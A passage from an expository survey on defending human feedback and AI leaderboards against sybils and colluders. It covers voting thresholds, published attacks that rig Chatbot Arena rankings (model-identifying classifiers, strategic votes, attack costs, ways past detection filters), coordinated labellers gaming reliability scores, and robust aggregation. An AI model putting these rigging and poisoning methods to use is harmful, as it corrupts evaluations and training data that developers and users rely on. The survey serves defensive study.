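They wanted the rule to have two properties. It is safe if a proposal never passes against the wishes of most honest people, including those who did not vote. It is live if the honest people who do vote can still pass a proposal when they all agree, even if every sybil opposes it. Let σ be the share of sybils among all accounts, and μ the share of honest people who do not vote. The rule is safe if

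τ ≥ (1 + σ)/(1 − μ) − 1

and live if

τ < 2(1 − σ − μ)/(1 − μ) − 1

τ can satisfy both conditions only when 3σ + 2μ < 1. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can be both safe and live beyond this limit.

Suppose 10 of 100 accounts are sybils, 20 belong to honest people who don't vote, and 70 belong to honest people who do. Then σ is 0.1 and μ is 0.2, so τ must be at least 0.375. At that minimum, the rule adds 30 votes for the status quo, and the proposal needs 56 of the 80 votes cast to win. Even if all ten sybils support it, 46 of those votes come from honest people, a majority of the 90. Under ordinary majority voting, the proposal would need only 41 votes, so 31 honest people and ten sybils could impose it on the other 59 honest people.

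The drawback is that some popular changes fail. If the sybils vote against a proposal, at least 56 of the 70 honest voters (80%) have to support it for it to pass.

This threshold is so high because the rule is designed for the worst case, in which everyone who stays at home prefers the status quo. If the honest voters are a random sample of all honest people, τ only needs to be σ/(1 − μ), or 0.125 in the example. The rule then adds ten votes, and the proposal needs 46 to pass. If the sybils oppose it, 66% of the honest voters must support it.

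Low turnout is a bigger obstacle than sybils in many online votes. Meir and colleagues mention a city budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout (μ = 0.925), no rule can meet both conditions under the cautious assumption, even without sybils.

The rule also needs a sensible default. When a developer is deciding whether to change a model's policy on some topic, the default can be to keep the old policy. A leaderboard has no obvious equivalent. Adding votes for last month's ranking would hold back every new model that deserved a higher rank.

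### How many votes it takes to move a model on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, for example, lets anyone vote on models' answers but hides the models' names until after the vote. An attacker who wants to promote one model must therefore first work out which answers come from it. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the wording of models' answers and could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time.

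They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the pair being compared. Since the site chooses the pairs, the attacker had to submit many more prompts than votes.

| Target's starting place | Move | Hostile votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Up to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
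| 3rd | Down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th | Up to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | Up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | Up to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th | Up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which was true of six of the eight one-place moves they simulated among the top five models. The other two moves, both between third and fourth place, took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

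Low-ranked models were easier to move mainly because they had fewer votes. If a model has won half of its 2,400 votes against equally strong opponents, a hundred extra wins raise its score by about 14 points on Arena's scale. For a model with 48,000 votes, the same hundred wins add less than one point. Every honest vote about the target model counters the attacker, unlike in the attacks on obscure subjects.

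How close the models' scores are also matters. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their effect, could change the order of the top models. The study involved no fake votes, so a change of one place may mean only that two models were already almost tied.

### Votes on other models

An attacker who votes only on the target model wastes most prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes on other models can also raise the target's ranking, because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together.

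Suppose model A has won 59 of 100 votes against model C, and model B has won 60 of 100. A and B have never been compared directly. A's score is 0.364 above C's (log(59/41)) and B's is 0.405 above C's (log(60/40)), so B ranks first. If someone then adds two votes for C over B, B's lead over C falls to 0.357 (log(60/42)), and A moves into first place although none of the new votes involved A.

Min and colleagues tested this on the same history of about 1.7 million votes. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who used every pair raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on pairs that included the target. Even when the target never appeared in the new pairs, it rose five or six places. The researchers also report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gain took 20,000, or about 1.2% of the number already on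 the leaderboard. Their totals count every pair the attacker receives, so they correspond to the prompt counts in the table above, not the vote counts.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes lifted some models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so a gain of two or three places there could take up to 100,000 strategic votes if that pattern holds. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the one in the test.

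### Defences and what the site has changed

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of actions, m is the number each account may take before the site blocks it, c_account and c_action are the costs of an account and an action, and c_detector is the cost of building the classifier. (The brackets mean rounding up.) With no defences, the classifier is almost the only expense, and they put it at $440. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top takes 206,000 prompts. If the site allowed 100 per account and accounts cost a dollar each, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts and the total would rise to only $2,500.

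Refusing to count repeated prompts would make the attack far more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing a classifier for each new prompt costs $2.20, or about $450,000 for the same attack. But a company promoting its own model could avoid this expense by hiding a watermark in the model's answers.

Defenders can also look for suspicious voters with a test that calculates how probable a person's votes would be if they shared ordinary users' preferences. It flags anyone whose record is less probable than 99% of simulated honest ones. Huang and colleagues found that this test caught attackers who voted at random on other models but missed those who followed the public ranking. Defenders could expose attackers who followed the ranking by publishing slightly false scores and watching who followed them, but adding more noise made the leaderboard less accurate.

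Min and colleagues tried three defences, and none stopped every attack. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same answer removed 80% of the gain from one crude strategy, but attackers can avoid suspension by voting randomly. A test for improbable votes worked until the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal. Its detection rate then dropped to 20%, and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

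The remaining defence discarded any vote for a model that the current scores gave little chance of winning. Even at the strictest setting, which discarded votes for models with less than a 30% chance, the best attacks still gained six or seven places. The filter also removes honest votes. If a model is expected to win a quarter of its contests against a stronger rival, this setting deletes all of those wins, which makes the existing ranking harder to correct.

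When Huang and colleagues contacted Chatbot Arena in August 2024, it already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users. Its operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. They were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the site tightened its limit on how often the most common prompts could count, which filters out about 10% of all votes. It also improved its filter for prompts that ask a model to identify itself, which removes less than 4%. These changes make it harder to reuse a few prompts that reveal which model is answering, but they are unlikely to stop a careful attacker, since Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not been trained on.

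Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. It does not specify whether voters must log in, and Arena invites people in its FAQ to submit as many votes as they like. The policy also allows the site to show new models more often. This helps the site score them quickly, but an attacker would also encounter them more often while they have few honest votes.

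### Manipulation without fake voters

Even a perfect identity check wouldn't stop a company from manipulating a leaderboard by adding candidates instead of voters. This is much like a sybil attack, except that the duplicates are candidates. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding ten copies of an existing model that lost to the model being promoted but did well against that model's rivals. The copies lowered the rivals' scores, and one promoted model rose from 19th place to 4th.

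People can also raise a model's rank by choosing prompts that suit it and then voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding votes on prompts in Hungarian, the language in which it ranked highest. Copies and chosen prompts together raised one model by 45 places.

They suggest countering skewed prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. To counter copies, they tested a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This version cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

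## Estimating which contributors to trust

Identity checks limit how many accounts one person can run, but they don't show whether that person's judgments are good. Many systems therefore estimate each contributor's reliability from their ratings, then give reliable contributors more weight or remove unreliable ones. This works well against carelessness, but it can increase a coordinated group's influence because the usual methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

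### Test questions

The simplest check is to mix in questions with known answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers and a contributor gets a share p of them right. If contributors make mistakes independently, the best way to combine their votes is to give each one the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

A contributor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, more than the combined weight of five contributors who are right 60% of the time (0.41 each). Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.20, because the opposite of their answer is usually correct.

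Short tests are imprecise. A contributor who gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 49% to 94%, and one in 18 people guessing at random would score at least as high. Longer tests need more known answers, which can be expensive to obtain, as Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) point out in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. An attacker can also pass by answering factual questions honestly and lying only about the target of the attack.

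In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) add that test questions make little sense for open-ended tasks with several equally good answers. Comparing chatbot responses is often such a task.

### Scoring contributors without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. They were thinking of errors in patient records, but researchers now use the method widely for crowdsourced labels. A common version goes as follows:

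1. Guess the answer to each question by majority vote.
2. Score each contributor by how often they agree with the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, weighting each contributor by their score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In this example, five contributors have each labelled six preference pairs.

| Contributor | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 | First score | Second score |
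|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | B | A | A | 83% | 93% |
| Ben | A | B | A | B | A | A | 83% | 93% |
| Cal | B | A | A | B | A | B | 67% | 55% |
| Dee | A | B | B | A | A | B | 67% | 53% |
| Eli | B | B | A | B | B | B | 67% | 55% |
| Majority | A | B | A | B | A | B | | |

Ana and Ben lose the vote on pair 6, but they agree with the majority on the other five pairs. Based on their first scores, the odds that each of them is right are 5 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for each of the others. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A on pair 6 are 5 × 5 to 2 × 2 × 2, or 25 to 8. A is therefore 76% likely, which overturns the majority vote.

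In the next round of scoring, choosing A on pair 6 earns 0.76 of a point and choosing B earns 0.24. With these scores, the probability of A rises above 99%.

The full method estimates how often each contributor gives each answer, depending on which answer is true. It can then correct for someone who leans towards one option, such as declaring a tie.

The table doesn't prove that Ana and Ben are right. Their scores are high largely because they agree with each other, and two accounts run by the same person would also score high this way.

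### How a coordinated group earns trust

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that contributors make mistakes independently given the true answer. Coordinated groups break this assumption. If nine people label every pair and four of them agree to give the wrong answer each time, the result depends on how accurate the five honest contributors are.

| | Honest contributors right 95% of the time | Honest contributors right 70% of the time |
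|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is correct | 77% of pairs | 17% of pairs |
| Group's first score | 23% | 83% |
| Honest contributors' first score | 82% | 47% |
| Correct answers after reweighting | Nearly 100% | None |
| Honest contributors' final score | 95% | 30% |

When the honest contributors are accurate, the coordinated group usually loses the first vote. Its members get negative weights, so their lies help to identify the correct answers. When the honest contributors are less accurate, a single mistake by one of them gives the group a majority. The group then gets high scores and wins every pair, and the honest contributors' votes count as evidence for the opposite answer.

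The outcome changes when honest contributors' accuracy crosses about 84%. By coincidence, this is roughly the accuracy that the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% agreement rate would imply if their errors were independent and every comparison had one correct answer.

A group that lies only about its target needs fewer members. Suppose two of nine contributors answer 90 ordinary pairs correctly and lie together about ten others, while the seven honest contributors are right 70% of the time. A majority vote would get about 65% of the targeted pairs right. But the two liars start with a score of 91%, compared with 71% for the honest contributors. After another round of scoring, the liars' answer is chosen even when all seven honest contributors give the correct one.

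Even a tiny share of contributors can be enough to make the aggregated labels wrong. Suppose 1,000 honest contributors who never make mistakes label five pairs each, so that each of 1,000 pairs gets five correct labels. Six colluders, only 0.6% of all contributors, will outvote them on every pair if they label all 1,000 incorrectly. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that majority voting then gets every answer wrong, as does the Dawid-Skene approach when it starts from the majority vote. A limit on labels per account would help here, since the six colluders supply more than half of all the labels.

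In a simulation, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added as many as 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Weighted voting did worse than a simple majority once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate up to about 35%, although their results became more erratic.

The same bias can arise without bad intent. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied medical tests whose errors have a shared cause. When two tests tend to fail on the same patients, latent class analysis can overestimate the accuracy of both and underestimate the accuracy of an independent third test.

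### Looking for outliers

Jagabathula and colleagues tried to identify hostile workers directly, assuming that most workers are honest. For each task on which workers disagree, their simpler algorithm gives each worker a penalty of one divided by the number who chose the same label. If eight workers choose A and two choose B, each worker who chose A gets a penalty of 1/8 and each who chose B gets 1/2. A worker's average penalty measures how unusual their labels are.

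This catches many workers who give the same answer to everything, but it would miss the six colluders. Each colluder would get a penalty of 1/6 per pair, less than the 1/5 each honest contributor would get.

A stricter version assigns one whole penalty to each side of a disputed task and spreads the penalties as evenly as possible among the workers eligible to receive them. It then sums each worker's penalties instead of averaging them. In the example, the 1,000 penalties for correct labels fall on 1,000 honest contributors, one each. The 1,000 penalties for incorrect labels fall on six colluders, about 167 each, so the colluders stand out.

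Attackers with 1,000 accounts who spread the work just as thinly would not stand out, so this defence still depends on identity checks. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that no method that uses only the labels can prevent all damage. If each task has r honest labels, k colluding accounts can corrupt at least about k/(2r) tasks in the worst case. With 100 accounts and five honest labels per task, that is ten tasks. If honest workers never make mistakes and the assignment of tasks to workers meets certain conditions, the stricter algorithm can keep the damage within a constant factor of the minimum.

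On five real datasets with 66 to 386 workers, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average. Many workers in these datasets gave the same answer every time, so the result mainly shows that the algorithms help against low-quality work.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* relaxes the assumption that all workers make independent errors. Its algorithm can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly, as long as each of the others makes mistakes independently and at a constant rate across tasks.

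### A few trusted judgments

If honest contributors are a minority, ratings alone cannot identify them. An attacker could create a group that behaves exactly like the honest one but with the items shuffled, so that it praises different items just as consistently. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that a small number of trusted ratings can reveal which group is honest.

In one model, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection. A fraction α of raters are reliable, and the rest may lie and collude in any way. The reliable raters should roughly agree on the ranking, so they form a large cluster. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five if α is 20%. The manager rates a random sample of items and chooses the cluster that agrees best with those ratings.

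Two raters seldom rate the same items, so the algorithm can't compare their ratings directly. Instead, it looks for a simple pattern across the whole table of ratings and uses it to estimate which items each rater would rate highest.

Suppose the manager wants the top fraction β of items and will accept an average quality up to t below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. With at least 99% probability, the algorithm succeeds if, up to constant factors,

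ratings per rater ≥ 1 / (β · α³ · t⁴)

manager's ratings ≥ log(1 / (α · β · t)) / (β · t²)

If there are about as many items as raters, the number of ratings needed from the manager and from each rater doesn't grow with the number of raters. But both numbers can be large. If α is 20% and β and t are both 10%, the formulas give about 6,200 ratings for the manager and 12.5 million for each rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters can probably be improved. The theorem shows that recovery is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical method at these settings.

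The guarantee also requires that the system assign items at random and that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly share the manager's ranking. A chatbot whose users choose what to ask and when to vote doesn't meet the random assignment condition. The manager rates last so that attackers can't adapt to the trusted ratings.

### When there is no correct answer

Estimating a contributor's reliability on questions of value requires a substitute for the correct answer. Jagabathula and colleagues use the population's majority opinion, so a contributor who sincerely disagrees with the majority is unreliable by definition.

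Suppose 30 of 100 contributors hold a minority view that affects a fifth of the pairs, and everyone mislabels 10% of pairs by accident. Majority members then agree with the consensus on 90% of pairs, and minority members on 74%. The log weights above reduce the minority's share of the total weight from 30% to 17%, even on pairs that have nothing to do with their view. Community Notes runs a similar risk when it filters out raters whose ratings often differ from a note's final status.

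Trusted ratings don't solve this problem, because if the contributors disagree about values, the manager's ratings select the cluster that shares the manager's values. Under Coyne's distinction, that is acceptable only if contributors are meant to extend the developer's judgment.

A developer could instead remove contributors who contradict their own earlier ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), this filter flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent contributors rated content as more harmful, so a developer who filters for consistency also adopts a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without noticing.

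The inconsistency was widespread, not limited to a few bad contributors. The typical contributor to the harm dataset gave similar prompts ratings at least 15 points apart about 37% of the time. Some of those prompts differed in meaning, but even when the researchers judged two prompts equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Contributors' backgrounds and personal traits explained little of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent contributors produces a better reward model.

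### Telling inconsistency, dissent and coordination apart

These three patterns call for different responses, but a low reliability score can result from any of them.

| Pattern | What happens | Useful evidence | Innocent or misleading causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | One person answers the same question differently | Repeated questions, some time apart | Prompts that look alike but differ in meaning |
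| Dissent | One person steadily disagrees with the majority | Steady answers to repeated questions, with no sign of shared control | People with similar views who vote alike |
| Coordination | Several accounts' ratings depend on one another | Bursts of ratings, repeated ratings of the same items, identical text | Breaking news, shared interests, copied phrases |

Honest dissenters and coordinated contributors can both disagree with the majority and agree among themselves, so neither pattern tells them apart. Consistency doesn't help much either, since a script can answer the same way every time. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common spam filters on subjective tasks and found that spammers were often less random than genuine contributors. Filters that look for unusual labels therefore risk removing people with minority opinions.

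A large overlap in the items two accounts rate can be strong evidence that they are coordinating if the system assigns items at random. If each account rates 50 of 10,000 items, they should have 0.25 items in common on average, so an overlap of 20 is almost impossible by chance. The evidence is much weaker if people choose what to rate, because those with the same interests will often choose the same items.

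Shared mistakes on test questions are stronger evidence of copying than shared opinions are. If two people each miss 20% of the questions independently, their mistakes should overlap on only about 4% of the questions. If they miss the same 20%, they may be copying each other, although a badly worded question can mislead many people at once.

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) use patterns in pairs of contributors' answers to identify adversaries who may be cooperating. They assume that honest contributors err independently, so people who share a minority view could look like a coordinated group.

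Attackers can also change their behaviour once they know what defenders look for. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) studied this problem in systems that use machine learning to detect malicious crowd workers, and warned that attackers may corrupt the detector's training data. Software can now pass for a real contributor, so a lack of suspicious signals is weak evidence that contributors are independent.

### Weighting preference training by reliability

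*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to preference pairs. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates how accurately each contributor reports a preference for response A, a preference for response B or a tie, and infers the most likely true preference for each pair. It then discards likely ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable contributors agree.

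If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, leaving out ties, the agreement score is

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P)

The score is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the weighted vote is evenly split. RGPO multiplies the pair's term in the DPO objective by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s is the score and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. A pair with a three-to-two split among equally reliable contributors gets 0.51, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous pair.

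The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 contributors. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and measured how often it beat an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. RGPO raised the win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from the inferred labels, since the win rate was 45.4% without the extra weighting. RGPO also raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, so the model learned from fewer but clearer comparisons.

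Results for other models and training methods were mostly positive but uneven. With DPO on the same dataset, Qwen2.5 7B's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score may reflect a lack of data rather than poor judgment.

RGPO needs several labels per pair and a way to track who gave them, and few public preference datasets have both. For a second dataset that lacked contributor IDs, Huang, Zong and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, which may combine different people under one score.

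The RGPO experiments covered ordinary disagreement and included no planted groups of coordinated attackers. Like Dawid-Skene, RGPO assumes that contributors' errors are independent, so a group that controls the consensus could raise its own reliability scores. Its unanimous votes would also get the highest training weight, and pairs on which honest people disagreed would get less.

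## Medians, trimmed means and other averages that limit a minority's pull

Reliability scores depend on working out which contributors are lying, and a coordinated group can exploit that process. The median and related rules count every contributor equally, without identifying liars, but combine the reports in a way that limits how far a minority can move the result. That limit depends on the size of the minority and on how closely the honest contributors agree.

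### Three alternatives to the mean

The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of reports. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. For single numbers it is the same as the median, because the total distance is smallest when equally many reports lie on each side. It is a separate rule when each report is a list of numbers.

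Suppose ten honest contributors score a response at 60, 62, 64 and so on up to 78. Three colluders then join and try to lower the result.

| Rule | Honest scores only | Colluders report 0 | Colluders report 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Median | 69 | 66 | 66 |
| Mean trimmed by three at each end | 69 | 66 | 66 |

When the colluders report 0, the mean falls by almost 16 points. The median becomes the seventh of thirteen scores, which is 66. Trimming removes the three zeros along with 74, 76 and 78, and the remaining scores also average 66.

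The median stays at 66 when the colluders report 60, because it depends only on how many scores fall on each side of it. In that case the mean is closer to the honest result. Robust rules limit the damage from extreme false scores but do little about modest ones, which are also harder to notice.

The median has a breakdown point of one half, so it withstands any colluding minority. The geometric median does too, a result from 1989. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) restates that result in terms of voting. A trimmed mean withstands only as many colluders as it discards at each end. In the example, discarding two scores at each end would leave one zero and give a result of 59.6. Choosing the trimming level therefore requires an upper limit on the share of hostile contributors, which the median does not require.

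The median is less precise than the mean when everyone is honest. If scores follow a bell curve and the pool is large, the median's typical error is about 25% greater, so it needs about 57% more ratings to be equally precise.

### How far colluders can move the median

Suppose there are n reports and a fraction ε comes from colluders. Half of all reports, n/2, lie below the median. To raise it as far as possible, the colluders all report very high scores, so every report below the median is honest. There are (1 − ε)n honest reports in total, so the share of them below the median is

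(n/2) / ((1 − ε)n) = 1 / (2(1 − ε))

If the colluders all report very low scores instead, they supply εn of the n/2 reports below the median. The honest share below it is then

(1/2 − ε) / (1 − ε)

The median always stays between these two percentiles of the honest scores. With 10% colluders, they are about the 44th and 56th; with 25%, the 33rd and 67th; and with 40%, the 17th and 83rd. In the example, three colluders among thirteen can move the median to the 35th or 65th percentile, which correspond to honest scores of 66 and 72.

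The limit on the median's shift is in percentiles, so its size in points depends on how the honest scores are spread. If they follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the 56th percentile is only 2.8 points above the middle. The same 10% of colluders could raise the mean by 5 points by reporting 100. The median's advantage over the mean can therefore be fairly modest on a scale with end points, but without them colluders can move the mean by any amount.

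### When honest people are divided

Suppose six honest contributors score a response 10 and five score it 90. The median is 10 and the mean is 46.4. If two colluders also report 90, the median jumps to 90, because the seventh of the thirteen scores is now a 90. The mean rises only to 53.1. A mean trimmed by two scores at each end behaves much like the ordinary mean, rising from 44.3 to 54.4.

The percentile limit still holds here. Two colluders among thirteen can raise the median to the 59th percentile of the honest scores, but every honest score above the 55th percentile is 90, so this shift of nine percentiles raises the median by 80 points.

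The median is robust only if many honest scores lie near the middle. On a question of taste or politics, honest scores may split into two camps with none in between, and a few colluders can then decide which camp's score becomes the result. The mean falls between the camps, so a small group cannot swing it from one to the other.

A preference label can only be A or B. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the median of the labels is the majority vote, so it protects against sybils no better than majority voting does. The median can add protection only when it is taken over finer-grained values, such as numerical scores, rewards learned separately from each person's labels, or model updates.

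When feedback comes as rankings, the Kemeny median is the ranking that disagrees with contributors' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) showed how computers without a trusted coordinator can approximate it when fewer than a third of them are hostile.

The median also depends on having enough honest ratings for each item. If only one person has rated a response, their score is the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing this weakness with regularised medians, which pull the result towards a default.

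### Why no rule survives a hostile half

Suppose ten contributors score a response 70 and ten score it 20, and one group is honest while the other is colluding. A rule that uses only the scores must give the same result whichever group is honest. That result will be at least 25 points from the honest score in one of the two cases. If the scale has no end points, the colluders can make this gap as large as they like.

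No rule can have a breakdown point above one half unless it uses outside information. Steinhardt and colleagues' method can work when only a minority of contributors are honest because a manager supplies trusted ratings.

### When exaggeration doesn't pay

Contributors have single-peaked preferences if each has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit Moulin (1980) with showing that the median is strategyproof for such preferences.

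Suppose eleven contributors favour scores of 60, 62 and so on up to 80, so the median is 70. The contributor who favours 64 wants a lower result, but reporting 0 leaves the median at 70 because 64 is already below it. Reporting a score above 70 would move the median further from 64. If the result were the mean instead, reporting 0 would lower it from 70 to 64.2, almost exactly the score they favour.

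The argument fails if the rule averages two middle scores. In the earlier group of ten honest contributors, the median is 69, the midpoint of 68 and 70. If the contributor who favours 68 reports 66 instead, the midpoint becomes 68. Moulin essentially solved this by adding a fixed imaginary vote, so that there is always a single middle score.

Moulin's result also shows that no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. But the three colluders who reported 0 still lowered the median, and if they really favour 0, they did so by voting truthfully. Strategyproofness only rules out gains from lying, so colluders still have an incentive to open more accounts.

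### Reports with several parts

Many reports contain more than one number, such as scores for accuracy, tone and safety. The simplest extension of the median to such reports is the coordinate-wise median, which takes a separate median for each number. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three people divide a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend everything on a different one. The proposed shares for each project are 1, 0 and 0, so every median is 0 and no project gets any money. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

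With the geometric median, every contributor pulls the result towards their own position with equal force, however far away they are, so a distant liar has no more influence than a nearby one. The result also always stays within the region that the contributors' positions span, which the coordinate-wise median does not guarantee.

However, with the geometric median, a contributor can bring the result closer to their favourite by lying. In one example with three contributors, the result is about 15% further from one person's favourite when that person reports honestly than when they tell the best lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no fixed limit on this gain holds in every case. With the coordinate-wise median, a single contributor cannot gain by lying, though groups can sometimes gain by coordinating.

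They also proved a more reassuring result for large pools of contributors whose positions are independent draws from a smooth distribution. With high probability, an honest report leaves the outcome at most about 1 + α times as far from a person's favourite as the best lie would. α depends on how much the other votes' resistance to a small push varies with direction. It is zero if the resistance is equal in all directions, and at least 0.25 if it is four times as strong in one direction as in another.

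The gain from misreporting is therefore largest when opinion is polarised on one issue and similar on the rest. A strategic contributor does best by reporting a position closer to the line along which most other votes are spread, which means voting mainly on the polarised issue. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised and the other issues count for less and less. But large gains require a very particular combination of positions, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

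### Combining updates to a model

The same rules can combine changes to a model instead of scores. During training, a computer calculates a gradient, a list of how the model's error would change with each parameter. In federated learning, each participant's device calculates a gradient from its own data, and a server averages the gradients to update a shared model. A developer could similarly calculate one gradient from each contributor's preference labels.

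Averaging model updates is no safer than averaging scores. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single hostile participant can make any weighted average of updates equal any value they choose, if they know what the others sent.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replaced the average with a median or trimmed mean of each parameter's gradient. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits evenly among simulated machines and gave the hostile machines false labels, with 0 in place of 9, 1 in place of 8 and so on. With two hostile machines out of 40, a simple model's accuracy fell from 88.0% without an attack to 76.8% with averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. With one hostile machine out of ten, a small neural network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% with averaging,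 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean.

They also worked out how the error depends on the amount of data. If each of m machines holds n examples and a share α of the machines is hostile, the trimmed mean's error is, up to constants and logarithms,

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

For problems with a single, well-defined best solution, no method's error can scale better with α, n and m. The median's error has an extra 1/n term because the median and the mean differ when the data are lopsided. Adding machines shrinks the second term but not the first, just as collecting more ratings doesn't remove coordinated bias. Adding examples per machine shrinks both.

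Extra examples help only if the honest machines draw their data from the same source, because their gradients then become more alike as they process more of it. Human contributors with different values would still disagree however many labels each provided, and more labels would only give a more precise estimate of that disagreement.

### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule for choosing one update from those sent by n participants when at most f of them are hostile. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.

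Krum ignores distant updates because two colluders could defeat a rule that picked the update closest to all the others. One would send an extreme update to shift the average, and the other would send an update at the new average, which the rule would then select.

In the example with ten honest scores and three colluders at 0, Krum adds up the squared distances from each score to its eight nearest neighbours and picks the score with the smallest total. The scores 68 and 70 tie, and both are closer to the honest mean than the median, 66, is. But if the colluders report 60 instead, the lower honest scores gain close neighbours, and Krum picks 64.

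The original guarantee for Krum requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, where f is the number of hostile participants and n is the total. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), a small change to the method lets it tolerate any hostile minority. The original guarantee also requires honest updates to be quite accurate. With 13 participants, three of them hostile, the true gradient has to be at least about eight times as large as the typical error in one honest update. Participants can reduce that error by using more examples for each update.

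### Small errors in many parameters

A language model can have billions of parameters, and colluders can shift each of them slightly. If a rule's output is off by 0.1 on each of 10,000 parameters, its Euclidean distance from the correct update is 0.1 × √10,000, or 10.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives an error of up to about σ√(εd) for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. Here ε is the fraction of malicious contributors, d is the number of parameters, and σ limits how much honest updates vary in any one direction. The best possible rules reduce the error to about σ√ε. With a million parameters, the error of the simple rules can be about a thousand times larger.

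More advanced rules can do better by analyzing all the parameters together. They can detect a shift across many parameters that a rule applied to each parameter separately will miss, but this can take a great deal of computation in a large model.

### What disagreement costs

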